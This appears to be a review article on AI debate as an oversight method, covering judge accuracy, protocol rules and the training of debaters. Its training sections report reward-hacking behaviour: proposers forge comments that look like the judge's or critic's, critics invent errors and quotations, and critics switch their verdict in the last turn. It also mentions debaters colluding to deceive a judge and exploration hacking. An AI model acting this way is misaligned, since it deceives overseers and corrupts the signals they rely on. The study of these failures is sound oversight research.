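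Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels of seven judges with different models and personas. The experiment cannot show whether the variety of models or of personas caused the gain. It does suggest that several copies of one model are a poor substitute for several different judges, since the copies are likely to make the same errors.

Carro and colleagues tentatively suggest that debate works best when the judge is moderately less able than the debaters. But people and language models differ in many other ways, including how much they already knew about these questions. The experiment is a good reason not to assume that a result for human judges will hold for AI judges, or the reverse.

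### Answering what you know and trusting the model on the rest

People can look like good supervisors without being able to evaluate an argument. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) raise this problem in *Confirmation Bias*, which reanalyses an influential 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues. In that experiment, which did not involve debate, people answered exam-style questions while chatting with a single language model. They did better than either the model alone or people without its help.

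Recchia and colleagues suggest that some of this gain came from people answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answer on the rest. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40% of the questions, and the model is right on 70% of all questions, including 70% of those the person doesn't know. The person would then score 82% (40% plus 70% of the remaining 60%), which is higher than the model's score even though they found no errors by examining its reasoning.

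The transcripts fit this explanation. In 399 conversations, people who ended with the right answer had written an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who ended with the wrong one. Accuracy was highest when people wrote no messages. If the gain came from questioning the model, one might expect people to answer more accurately after longer conversations. But people may also talk longer about harder questions, so Recchia and colleagues claim only that the strategy may explain part of the result. They found no such pattern in the experiment's other task, where people had no time to read the long stories they were asked about and so could not answer from their own knowledge.

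The strategy stops working as oversight once the model knows everything the person knows. The person then contributes nothing, so the pair is exactly as reliable as the model, and if the model is deceptive, the person accepts its lies.

Experiments are open to this criticism to different degrees, depending on whether a judge can gain from prior knowledge and from trusting the model:

| Design | Can the judge gain from prior knowledge? | Can the judge gain by trusting the model? |
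|---|---|---|
| One model gives the answer it thinks correct | Yes | Yes |
| Consultant with a randomly assigned answer | Yes, on real-world questions | No |
| Debate with assigned sides about a hidden fictional story | Hardly at all | No |
| Debate with assigned sides about real-world facts | Yes | No |
| One model proposes an answer and another criticises it | Yes | Yes |
| Debaters may settle on a shared answer | Yes | Yes |

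This criticism applies less to the main human debate studies. When two copies of a model defend opposite answers, the judge can't choose between them by trusting the model. Michael and colleagues and Khan and colleagues also used stories for which prior knowledge was little help. Carro and colleagues used real facts, but they measured what each person believed beforehand, so prior knowledge alone cannot explain why people improved. The criticism applies more directly to designs in which the judge can see which answer the model prefers, and to Jiang and colleagues' protocol, whose AI judge accepted almost every answer the debaters agreed on.

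However, these studies avoid the problem by making the model defend falsehoods half the time, and they compare debate with a consultant who is just as unreliable. Recchia and colleagues argue that researchers should also compare debate with open consultancy, in which the model gives its own best answer. They know of no published test with human judges and a leading model in which any oversight method beat open consultancy.

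That comparison can be demanding. In Carro and colleagues' study, people were right 57.6% of the time after reading a debate, while GPT-5.2 was right 84.8% of the time before reading one. On these questions, a person would have done much better by asking GPT-5.2 and believing it. Debate can still be useful, because its purpose is to supervise models that might not tell the truth. The human studies support using it to check an unreliable model, but they do not yet show that it works better than believing a mostly reliable one.

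Recchia and colleagues' own experiments had the same difficulty. In the first, 192 people answered difficult two-choice questions on law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language, with help from GPT-3.5. The model alone scored 75%. People who chatted with it scored 69%, and those who also read a debate scored 73%. The debate had only one turn, with an argument for each answer and no replies.

In the second experiment, 106 people saw GPT-4's answer to each of 48 questions and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half also received research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. Those with the research questions scored 73% and the others 74%, while GPT-4 scored 75%. Research made people more confident in the model's answer even when that answer was wrong, and one participant wrote that they "had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

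Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports one's existing beliefs. Participants often took their failure to find contrary evidence as support for GPT-4. An opposing debater could help by presenting that evidence, but judges might discount it if they already knew the model's own answer. In the human debate studies, equally capable debaters argued the two sides, and the judge did not know which answer they would have chosen freely. A supervisor checking a trusted system's answer would usually know which answer the system had chosen.

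## Which rules change the verdicts of weaker AI judges?

Most comparisons of single debate rules use an AI model as the judge because they need many verdicts. A study needs about 1,100 verdicts under each rule to distinguish 80% judge accuracy from 75%, at the usual standards of significance. Carro and colleagues' 2026 experiment had at most 127 people in any condition. Kenton and colleagues made about five million calls to language models for their 2024 experiments, which let them vary the task, the judge and several rules.

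Results with an AI judge apply directly when the real judge will also be an AI model, as it often is in training. They are weaker evidence about people. In one comparison, people became more accurate after the same debates that made some small models less accurate. Kenton and colleagues read 12 logic debates that Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, had judged wrongly. In 11, the judge made a logical error, often after the honest debater had correctly identified the flaw. They also suspect that judging debates is unfamiliar to models because developers train them mainly to answer questions directly. If a rule has no effect on an AI judge, the rule may be useless, or the judge may be unable to use what the rule brings out.

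### Assigned or chosen sides

Kenton and colleagues first assigned each debater a side. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued both sides, and four models judged, ranging from the small Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro. Debate beat consultancy across their tasks, but it did less well against judges answering alone. On text questions without a hidden article, GPT-3.5 gained slightly from debate and Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no clear change. Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was as strong as the debaters, both did better alone.

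They then asked what happens when the first debater chooses its side. They reused the existing debates and counted the debater whose side matched the model's own answer as the first debater. That answer was right for 88% of the questions with a hidden article, 84% of the other text questions and 71% of the questions with images. They compared this setup with open consultancy, using the same answers.

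Judges were much more accurate with debate than with open consultancy when the model had chosen the wrong answer, but somewhat less accurate when it had chosen the right one, because the opponent cast doubt on a correct claim. The model chose the right answer 84% of the time, so losing one point of accuracy on right choices cancels a gain of about five points on wrong ones. Overall, judges were no more accurate with debate than with open consultancy on any type of task, and weaker judges were less accurate with debate. Debate could still be preferable in training, since it rewards fewer wrong answers.

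A debater that knows its judge's views may also choose the side it expects the judge to like. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested this on 145 moral and opinion questions in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*. They first established which side each of four models consistently took, then described a judge with the opposite views and asked the model which side it wanted to defend. The models often switched to the judge's side, but rarely switched when they were told nothing about the judge. The side a debater chooses is therefore poor evidence of what it believes if it knows the judge's views.

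In the debates that followed, all four models won more often when they argued for their own view. Carro and colleagues take this as evidence that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. But the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, chose the same side of a question about 85% of the time, whoever was arguing. If the judge shared the debaters' views on most questions, models would win more often with their own view even if they argued equally well for both. Unlike the debates, a separate comparison of single arguments favored those that models wrote against their own view, which GPT-5 rated as clearer and more relevant.

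### Speaking in turn or at the same time

When debaters take turns speaking for three rounds, the second speaker can answer all three of the opponent's speeches, but the first can answer only the opponent's first two. When they write each round's speeches at the same time, each debater can answer only the opponent's first two.

Carro and colleagues ran 290 sequential debates for each of the six possible pairs of models. If order made no difference, the second speaker would win about 145 of them. In five of the six pairs, the second speaker won more than about 161, the threshold for statistical significance. The exception was the pair that matched the strongest debater, OpenAI's o3, with the weakest, Gemini 2.0 Flash.

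Part of this advantage may come from which side each model argued. In the sequential debates, one model chose its side to suit the described judge, and the other took the remaining side. The real judge did not hold the described judge's views and was instructed to be objective. If the model that chose its side usually spoke first, the first speaker may often have argued the side that the real judge found less plausible.

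On questions with correct answers, Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference in judge accuracy between the two turn orders. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) also found none on 100 school mathematics problems. These results are compatible with a second-speaker advantage. Suppose a judge is right 80% of the time when the honest debater speaks last and 60% when the dishonest one does. If each speaks last equally often, the judge's average accuracy is 70%, the same as that of a judge who ignores order and is right 70% of the time.

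The main reason to use simultaneous turns is therefore fairness to the debaters. If the second speaker has an advantage, training rewards a model for speaking second, which adds noise to the reward even if average accuracy stays the same. Simultaneous turns avoid this with no measured loss of accuracy. They also let researchers show the judge the same debate with the speeches swapped, which makes no sense when one speech answers the other. This is useful because AI judges often favour an answer because of its position. Kenton and colleagues found that this bias was stronger in debate than in the other protocols, and concluded that randomising the order is enough to keep it from distorting average accuracy.

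### One criticism or a full exchange

In Elasky and colleagues' protocol, the proposer solves a problem and the critic, a copy of the same model, says whether it agrees and why. They then exchange rebuttals but cannot change their positions, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct.

Their May 2026 study used 976 programming problems and the 120 abstract visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. Programs counted as correct if they passed hidden tests, and puzzle solutions if they exactly matched the answer grid. Each debater was paired with a weaker judge from the same model family, such as Alibaba's Qwen or OpenAI's open gpt-oss models. The judge saw the whole problem, so the debaters had an advantage in capability but not in information.

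The table gives judge accuracy, calculated from the published error rates, under four conditions. In the first, the judge saw only the solution. In consultancy, the proposer then defended it. The last column shows how often the critic's own agreement or disagreement was correct.

| Debater and judge | Solution only | Consultancy | Critic's first message | Full debate | Critic alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
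| Gemini 3.1 Pro, 3 Flash (puzzles) | 75.8% | 80.8% | 90.8% | 91.7% | 90.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 (puzzles) | 63.0% | 69.7% | 80.0% | 80.7% | 78.1% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, 35B (code) | 78.3% | 80.5% | 88.7% | 87.9% | 89.4% |
| gpt-oss-120B, 20B (code) | 83.3% | 81.9% | 82.0% | 83.1% | 79.8% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B (code) | 74.9% | 76.4% | 77.4% | 77.6% | 76.4% |

Debate raised accuracy by seven to eleven points over consultancy for the first three pairs and made no clear difference for the other two. Consultancy was harder to beat here than in most comparisons, because the consultant argued for its own answer, which was right 60% to 74% of the time. Most of the gain came from rejecting wrong solutions. With the Gemini pair, for example, the judge wrongly accepted a solution in 18.3% of all cases after consultancy and in 8.3% after debate. On the programming problems, using two independent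 consultants instead of one left the larger Qwen judge's score about the same and lowered the smaller one's.

In June, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal added more than 700 competition mathematics problems in *When does debate help a weak judge?* They had left mathematics out in May because faulty reasoning can lead to a correct final number, in which case the answer key and a careful judge disagree. Their main score, macro-F1, runs from 0 to 1 and averages how well the judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies wrong ones. If 60.8% of solutions are correct, a judge that accepts everything has an accuracy of 60.8% but a macro-F1 of 0.378.

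| Debater and judge (mathematics) | Solution only | Consultancy | Critic's first message | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| gpt-oss-120B, 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

Debate significantly outperformed consultancy for the first two pairs, but only the first pair did better with debate than with the solution alone. A consultant's defence lowered all three judges' scores, so a protocol could beat consultancy in mathematics just by lowering scores less.

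A reader objected that macro-F1 favours judges who accept and reject about equally often, which could overstate the benefit of debate because consultancy makes judges more inclined to agree. Plain accuracy also rose significantly in the same five of the eight combinations of models and subject, which largely answers the objection. For the larger Qwen pair in mathematics, however, accuracy rose by only 2.5 points, while macro-F1 rose by 15.5.

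The rebuttals made almost no difference to the verdicts. In the three pairs that gained from debate in May, the judge gave the same verdict with and without rebuttals in 94% to 99% of cases. In mathematics, two of the three pairs scored higher without them. On the programming problems, leaving out the rebuttals roughly halved the text that the larger Qwen pair had to process. Kenton and colleagues had also found no significant loss when they cut debates from three rounds to one.

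Replies may still help in other settings. Here, the critic's first message already checked the whole solution, and the critic could not change its mind later. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues found no effect from doubling the number of turns, but they point out that in the original theory longer debates help only on more complex problems. Their school mathematics problems may have been too easy to show a benefit. Rebuttals may also affect what debaters learn in training, which these experiments did not measure.

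### A critic better than the judge

In the May study, debate helped only where the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones. Elasky and colleagues compared the critic's macro-F1 with the judge's when the judge saw only the solution. The critic scored clearly higher in the three pairs that benefited from debate, 0.7 points higher in the smaller Qwen pair and slightly lower in the gpt-oss pair. In all five pairs, the debater was better at checking solutions than at producing them, so that advantage alone was not enough for debate to help.

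A second condition is that the judge checks the criticism instead of just summarising it. One programming problem asked for a tree with *n* nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given total. The smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1, but the proposed program rejected only totals below *n*. Without a critic, the judge reran the sample inputs and accepted the program. After the critic explained the true minimum, the judge tried three nodes and a total of 3, saw that the smallest possible total was 5, and rejected the program.

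The gpt-oss judge did the opposite on another problem. The program printed 4 instead of 1 for an input of 0, and the critic named that input in its last speech. The judge wrongly stated in a table that the program treated 0 as a special case, and accepted the program with 99% confidence. Among this judge's correct verdicts, the share that included a real check fell from 67–82% without a critic to 16–31% with one.

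These conditions are plausible, but five pairs are too few to establish them. In every pair, either both conditions held or neither did, so the study cannot show which matters more. The figures on checking also come from a single AI reviewer, and no person verified its labels.

The last column of the first table shows that, in the three pairs that gained, the judge's accuracy after debate was within three points of the critic's own, so a user could have dropped the judge and followed the critic. Elasky and colleagues say in June that the judge was probably "just rubber stamping", even though it was instructed to verify the solution itself. For the larger Qwen pair, the judge's recall, roughly the share of cases it classified correctly, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. Harder questions explain some of that drop, since critics err more on them.

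The same reader doubted that this was adversarial debate and called it a "scaffolded grader". Elasky and colleagues agreed that it was not adversarial. The critic had no reason to deceive, so the results show that a weak judge can benefit from an honest and more capable critic, but not that it could catch a dishonest one.

### How large can the capability gap be?

A judge that is nearly as good as the critic has little to gain from debate. Elasky and colleagues replaced the judge in the larger Qwen pair with the debater model and had it read the same programming transcripts. Debate's advantage over consultancy fell from 14.0 points of macro-F1 to 3.3. The score after debate stayed about the same, but the stronger judge did much better without a critic.

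Simpler instructions had a similar effect. The original prompt told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and build its own test, which sometimes led the judge to invent errors in correct programs. Without those instructions, the original judge became more accurate in consultancy, and debate's advantage fell to 7.3 points. About half of the headline gain for this pair therefore came from a prompt that made the judge less accurate in consultancy, the baseline. The gpt-oss judge did worse with the simpler prompt, partly because it produced more verdicts that software could not read.

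What happens as the gap grows is the subject of Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. They gave each model one rating as a judge and another as a debater, using the Elo system from chess. If the judge's rating is *J* and the debater's is *D*, the judge's expected chance of success is

1 / (1 + 10^((*D* − *J*)/400)).

They then plotted these ratings against each model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between two chatbots' replies. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, models with higher Arena ratings were better judges but no more successful as debaters. Engels and colleagues expected this, because each debater faces an opponent who resists it. The pattern was similar on two other question sets, but on a third, neither judge nor debater ratings changed much with Arena rating.

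They used the fitted lines to estimate how often a chain of oversight would succeed. In the chain, a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still, and every step must succeed. With a total gap of 400 points, at which people would prefer the stronger model's replies about ten times out of eleven, the estimated success rate was 51.7% for debate and between 9.4% and 13.5% for the three other oversight games they studied.

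Debate looks far better than the other games only because its judge chooses between two sides, so guessing succeeds half the time. Random play in the other games almost never wins. The estimate of 51.7% for debate is therefore barely above chance, and it was extrapolated from fitted lines rather than measured.

Engels and colleagues assume that the debaters really oppose each other, but say that advanced systems might instead work together to deceive the judge. Their encouraging result depends on that opposition. Debaters' ratings stay flat as capability grows because a more capable liar also faces a more capable opponent. The experiment provides no evidence that the extra capability would still cancel out if the opponent stopped resisting.

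### Is judge accuracy the right measure?

Measuring judge accuracy requires a correct answer key. In an earlier experiment on a different set of programming problems, Elasky and Nakasako found that judges accepted 90% of programs marked wrong after debate, against 30% when they saw only the solution. They traced the result to faulty tests and unclear instructions. One problem asked for a value for every day in a range, including both end dates. For 1 to 10 January, that is ten values, but the test's expected output had nine. Both debaters wrote programs that returned ten, and the judge was scored as wrong for accepting them. An automated review flagged 57% of the 1,140 problems, and Elasky and colleagues left the set out of their main results.

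Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues argue that accuracy is the wrong measure even with a perfect answer key. Imagine a protocol in which the AI system chooses an answer and the judge always believes it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the correct answer to more than 90% of a sample of school mathematics problems, so this judge would be over 90% accurate without supervising anything. They propose measuring how much better a system scores by arguing for the truth than by arguing for a falsehood. If *T* is the probability the judge gives the system's answer when it is true, and *F* the probability when it is false, their agent score difference is

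log *T* − log *F*.

The table applies this to three protocols, using invented numbers. It assumes that a judge who gives an answer an 80% probability chooses it 80% of the time.

| Protocol | *T* | *F* | Accuracy if the system is truthful 90% of the time | Accuracy if truthful 50% of the time | Agent score difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believe every answer | 1.0 | 1.0 | 90% | 50% | 0 |
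| Consultancy | 0.8 | 0.6 | 76% | 60% | 0.29 |
| Debate | 0.7 | 0.3 | 70% | 70% | 0.85 |

With a mostly truthful system, blind belief is the most accurate protocol and debate the least. The agent score difference reverses the order, because a system loses nothing by lying under blind belief but loses a great deal under debate. If the system became less truthful, accuracy would fall under the first two protocols and stay the same under debate. The example supports the argument when the goal is to choose a training method, because the incentive matters most there. Someone who only wants answers today from a mostly truthful system would still be right to prefer blind belief.

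The logarithm can mislead too. With *T* = 0.10 and *F* = 0.01, the difference is 2.30, the highest so far, although the judge rejects true answers nine times out of ten. In their experiment, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues use a version based on squared errors, which largely avoids this problem. It equals 2(*T* − *F*), which is 0.18 here and 0.8 for the debate in the table.

On that version, debate scored between 1.37 and 1.42 in their experiment, compared with 1.24 for the judge's unaided opinion and 1.23 for a single argument without questions. Consultancies in which the judge could ask questions scored only 0.28 to 0.37. This large gap may not be due to the questions alone, because the consultants' instructions were worded differently from those of the other debaters. The experiment used 100 problems and one judge, GPT-4o-mini.

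In simultaneous debates between identical models with assigned sides, the agent score difference is equivalent to judge accuracy, because the judge reads the same exchange whichever debater is being scored. Accuracy is therefore adequate for comparing most rules within such debates. It is less informative when the systems choose their own positions, as in Elasky and colleagues' protocol. Calculating the agent score difference for that protocol would require debates in which the proposer deliberately defends a wrong solution, which they did not run.

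## What do debaters learn when they are trained under these rules?

Debaters learn to do whatever wins with their judge, which can mean giving better answers, using better tricks or both. In two 2026 studies, researchers trained a model to propose and criticise solutions to mathematics problems before a weaker judge. The proposed solutions became more accurate in both studies, but the critics also learned to manipulate the judge. In one study, accuracy collapsed unless the researchers limited how much the critic could write.

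### How the training loop works

In the 2026 experiment by Kenton and colleagues, where one model plays both proposer and critic, the loop repeats four steps:

1. The training program picks a problem and one turn of the debate, for example the critic's.
2. The model plays the debate up to that turn, then writes several alternative versions of the turn.
3. The debate continues from each version to its end, and the judge votes on who won.
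4. The program adjusts the model so that it becomes more likely to write the versions that earned more votes.

The judge never changes, and neither the judge nor the training program has the correct answer.

Small weaknesses in the rules matter more when training repeatedly rewards debaters for exploiting them. Suppose that 1% of a critic's messages are bluffs about errors that don't exist, and that a bluff wins slightly more often than an honest message. Someone who runs a single debate probably won't see a bluff. But if each training update raises the odds of bluffing by 2%, the critic bluffs about 7% of the time after 100 updates, 79% after 300 and more than 99% after 500. These numbers are invented, but any trick that is rewarded more than the alternatives will spread in this way.

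Tricks may also carry over to new problems more easily than skills. When Kenton and colleagues rewarded the model according to an answer key, it earned much more reward on the problems it had trained on than on new ones. This gap was much smaller when the reward was a judge's verdict. They suggest that a judge makes similar errors on all sorts of questions, while mathematical skills apply to particular ones. A model could therefore learn a trick from a few problems and use it everywhere. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, also considers the problem structural when a model trains against its own verdicts without reference answers.

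### Early gains with hidden stories

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) reported the first clear benefit from training debaters. They trained a small open model, Llama 3 8B, to argue for assigned answers about stories that the judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, could not read. Each debater wrote two speeches, each at the same time as its opponent's. Against other versions of itself, the model won 31% of debates before this training and 67% after. Judge accuracy rose by four percentage points.

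Training a consultant raised its success rate with the judge from 36% to 50% but did not make the judge more accurate. After training, debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the story, while consultants seemed to quote less, and 98% of the quoted material in the consultants' second speech repeated the first. The debaters that did best with the trained judge also did best with GPT-4o, which was not trained to judge. This was much less true of the consultants, who may have learned tricks that worked on only one judge.

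The debaters' replies to each other added little to judges' accuracy. Judges averaged 77% with debate and 75% when they read arguments from two consultants who had not seen each other's. Debates with one round, in which nobody could reply, were as useful as debates with two. The judge apparently benefited from comparing the evidence for both answers, and training taught the debaters to supply more evidence. This is encouraging mainly for tasks where the debaters have information the judge lacks.

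### Mathematics before a weaker judge

Kenton and colleagues tested training with a capability gap between debaters and judge. Their debaters came from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash class, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a school competition, and the judge could solve about two thirds of them on its own. The proposer started slightly below that level but soon overtook it.

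The proposer chose its own answer, and the critic then argued against it. For comparison, the researchers also trained the same model in two other setups. In one, there was no critic, so the judge read only the solution. In the other, an answer key replaced the judge. They held back half the problems for testing.

| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge who reads the solution only | 72.6% |
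| Judge who also reads a criticism | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with the answer key, but that gain was only two points. The difference after accuracy peaked matters more. The proposer's accuracy stayed near its peak when it trained with a critic, but fell without one, even as its reward kept rising. A developer without an answer key cannot see when accuracy peaks, so a method that keeps accuracy near its peak is much safer to use.

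The critic mainly kept the judge from getting worse, rather than improving it. Kenton and colleagues measured the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The correlation fell steadily without a critic and stayed stable for much longer with one.

Without a critic, the proposer learned to insert comments made to look as if the judge or the critic had written them. These comments appeared in about 90% of its solutions when training was 30% complete, and in nearly all of them by 60%. The proposer also used an authoritative tone and declared some problems flawed. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic present, the proposer did not develop the same habits, though it still took shortcuts and occasionally said the problem was at fault.

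The comparison has some weaknesses. Debate training used a learning rate four times lower, to keep the two roles stable, and only half of each batch trained the proposer's solutions, so the delay in judge hacking may partly reflect slower learning. Kenton and colleagues also acknowledge that their estimate that debate's peak was almost certainly higher is overconfident, because it treats several attempts at one problem as independent.

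### An instruction to concede

The critic's usual prompt described it as an "Honest Broker" and told it to confirm correct solutions. It often did so early in training, but by late training it rarely conceded anything. Another version of the prompt asked for the strongest evidence against a solution and told the critic never to suggest that the solution was correct. Critics trained with either prompt ended up behaving the same way.

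This happens because the two players' rewards add up to one, so a critic that confirms a correct solution gives up almost its whole reward. Under the 2020 rules, a debater could concede a minor objection and still win with the rest of its case. This critic has no other case, so admitting that a solution is correct only loses it votes. A critic instructed to concede is unlikely to keep doing so after training if conceding lowers its reward.

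The trained critic pointed out steps that the proposer had skipped, but it also quibbled about wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. Kenton and colleagues accept that the critic may lie, because developers would keep only the proposer's first answer after training. They compare the critic to a motivated defence attorney. The comparison works only if the judge sees through bad arguments, because otherwise the proposer loses reward even when its solutions are correct.

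The judge favoured longer messages, so in preliminary runs without a length limit, the critic wrote longer and longer ones, won on almost every problem and made the proposer's accuracy collapse. Kenton and colleagues solved this by penalising messages longer than 50, 100 or 150 words, with similar results for each limit. However, a short limit may prevent a critic from explaining a subtle error, and with the 150-word limit the critic already used more bold text and emphatic language. Kenton and colleagues conclude that judge hacking is probably the default result of debate training unless developers restrict the players.

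A further test shows how much the judge limits the critic. The researchers used an answer key to train one critic to classify solutions as right or wrong, and it learned to do so. Another critic, trained to convince the judge of the correct verdict, improved only slowly. Elasky and colleagues had found that an untrained critic helps when it classifies solutions better than the judge does, but even a critic that classifies solutions correctly must still be able to persuade the judge.

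### When the judge is weaker still

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than fifty words. They also tested adding a rebuttal, in which the proposer answered the criticism. Accuracy held up best with the rebuttal, less well with the criticism alone and worst with neither. The weakened judge with a rebuttal came close to the accuracy that the normal judge reached with one criticism. Preliminary runs with the normal judge had shown no benefit from a rebuttal.

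The arguments did not become more honest. The critic invented quotations and falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the problem, and the proposer replied with capital letters and accusations. Even so, the judge paid more attention to the mathematics when it had read both sides. This suggests that a rebuttal can help by cancelling some of the criticism's effect, even if neither player learns to argue well.

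Training also taught the proposer to ignore an instruction to mislead. The researchers told it to give wrong answers, and at first it did, sometimes revealing the plan in its solution. It later stopped, presumably because correct solutions won more often, and its peak accuracy was similar to that of a normal proposer. A critic told to mislead the weakened judge kept inventing errors because this was still rewarded. Kenton and colleagues call this a mild test. It does not cover exploration hacking, in which a model deliberately avoids trying the behaviour that training would reward.

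### A critic that changes its verdict at the end

Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with concurrent work by Wells and colleagues, in which the proposer improved while judge hacking got worse. The debaters in that experiment were copies of Qwen3-30B, an open model from Alibaba, and the problems came from the harder levels of MATH, a standard collection of competition questions. The judge was either the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B or the same Qwen model.

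Wells and colleagues compared four ways of training the proposer:

- An answer key supplied the reward.
- The judge read only the proposed solution.
- The judge also read one criticism.
- The judge read a criticism, the proposer's rebuttal and a final message from the critic.

The proposer's accuracy on new problems rose in all four training setups. With the Llama judge, both debate formats did better than the judge alone and worse than the answer key. With the Qwen judge, the four results were hard to tell apart because that judge could classify solutions almost perfectly at the start. These results come from a single random seed, and the researchers had spent more effort improving the prompts for debate than those for the judge alone.

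The judge became less accurate. In the longer format with the Llama judge, the share of correct verdicts fell sharply after the first 50 training steps, mainly because the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The Qwen judge's accuracy fell in the same way but more slowly. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in strong, emotive language. In the longer format, it first said the solution appeared correct, waited for the rebuttal and then declared it wrong in its final message.

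The proposer kept improving under such a judge because the training algorithm compares eight attempts at the same problem and needs only a difference in reward between good and bad ones. If the judge accepts 30% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones, most correct solutions lose, but they still earn more on average than wrong ones. The proposer stops learning only if the critic gets both kinds rejected equally often. A developer who only wants a better proposer may therefore be able to tolerate some judge hacking, but one who plans to rely on the judge's verdicts cannot.

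The two studies differ in too many ways to tell why the judge stayed stable in only one of them. Kenton and colleagues used more capable models, harder problems and strict limits on how much the critic could write. They also point out that Wells and colleagues' model had nearly mastered its problems and could reason for only 768 tokens (words or parts of words) per message.

### Who gets the last word

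Wells and colleagues blame the critic's behaviour partly on its last-mover advantage, since nobody can answer its final message. The advantage is probably greatest for bad arguments. Invented numbers illustrate this:

| Criticism | Chance of winning if the proposer can reply | Chance of winning if it cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Real error | 85% | 90% |
| Invented error | 20% | 70% |

The critic gains five points by waiting when the error is real and fifty when it is invented. Training under this turn order therefore rewards the critic for holding back claims, especially those the proposer could refute. A critic that speaks only once can't save claims for later, but it can still adapt its attack to a solution that the proposer can no longer defend.

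*Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety* (2026), an online post by a former competitive debater, recommends a rule from American policy debate that bars new arguments in rebuttals. In that format, each side first gives long speeches that set out its arguments, then shorter rebuttals, and the side that defends the proposition speaks first and last. Under this rule, a critic that began by approving the solution could not attack it at the end.

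A ban on all new arguments would stop the critic from answering a new false claim in the proposer's rebuttal. A reader who works on AI debate therefore suggested a narrower rule, under which each argument must appear in the first speech or respond directly to something new. This rule requires the judge to recognise what is new, which a judge that gives in to emotive language may fail to do. The critic could also list many vague doubts in its first speech and develop whichever one the proposer failed to answer.

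Wells and colleagues suggest two other remedies:

- *Simultaneous final statements.* The critic could no longer adapt its last message to the proposer's. But as the same reader noted, both sides could still save a surprise for the end.
- *A penalty for spurious criticism.* The critic would lose a lot of reward if the proposer showed that its objection was baseless. This again depends on a judge who can tell.

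The rules could also let a debater give up some points for another round, as Barnes and Christiano's later rules did. A proposer who faces a false claim at the end could then refute it. This seems the most promising remedy because the judge doesn't have to decide which arguments are allowed.

Other readers with debating experience doubted that human formats have much more to offer. They had seen competitors learn to speak extremely fast and misuse fashionable phrases because judges rewarded it. Requiring a complete case at the start also gives up debate's main theoretical attraction, that debaters can explore an argument too large for anyone to write out. None of these remedies seems to have been tested in training yet. The nearest evidence is that a rebuttal helped Kenton and colleagues' weakened judge, but it gave the proposer both an extra turn and the last word, and either could explain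 the gain.

### Does the critic need training too?

In self-play, the critic is supposed to improve along with the proposer and keep finding its new weaknesses. Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs support this, because training with critics that did not learn gave results no better than training without a critic.

Arcadia Alignment, a research group, reached a different result in 2026 using a substitute for training that takes less compute. For each question, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 criticisms of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each criticism. A weaker judge scored the resulting debates. The group then calculated how accurate the proposer would be if it always submitted whichever of several solutions scored best with the judge and the critic chose its messages just as carefully.

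On programming problems, choosing the solutions the judge rated highest made the proposer less accurate when there was no critic. Adding a critic reversed this effect, but it made almost no difference whether the critic chose its most damaging message or a random one. Rebuttals increased accuracy further on programming problems and visual puzzles, but reduced it on proofs in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics.

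The group used only 28 questions and says it could not have detected a small benefit from a stronger critic. Choosing among existing drafts also can't reproduce the gradual discovery of new tricks over hundreds of training updates, when a fixed critic would be most likely to fall behind. Kenton and colleagues' evidence comes from actual training, but they give few details of those runs. So far, there is better evidence that a critic helps than that the critic has to learn.

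Theory also gives reason to doubt that competition is always the best way to learn. Proofs about debate usually assume that the debaters know how the judge will rule. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption. In its model, the debaters know only a set of possible judges, and after each debate they see the verdict but never the correct answer. A mistake is a round in which the proposer gives a wrong answer.

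In some specially constructed cases, debaters who compete never learn to answer correctly, while debaters who cooperate learn to do so after a fixed number of mistakes. Cooperating debaters can choose the arguments whose verdicts will teach them the most about the judge, whereas a competing critic chooses arguments to win. The result assumes that the cooperating debaters both want correct answers, but it shows that zero-sum scoring can slow learning even when the judge makes no errors.

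### Debates between perfect players

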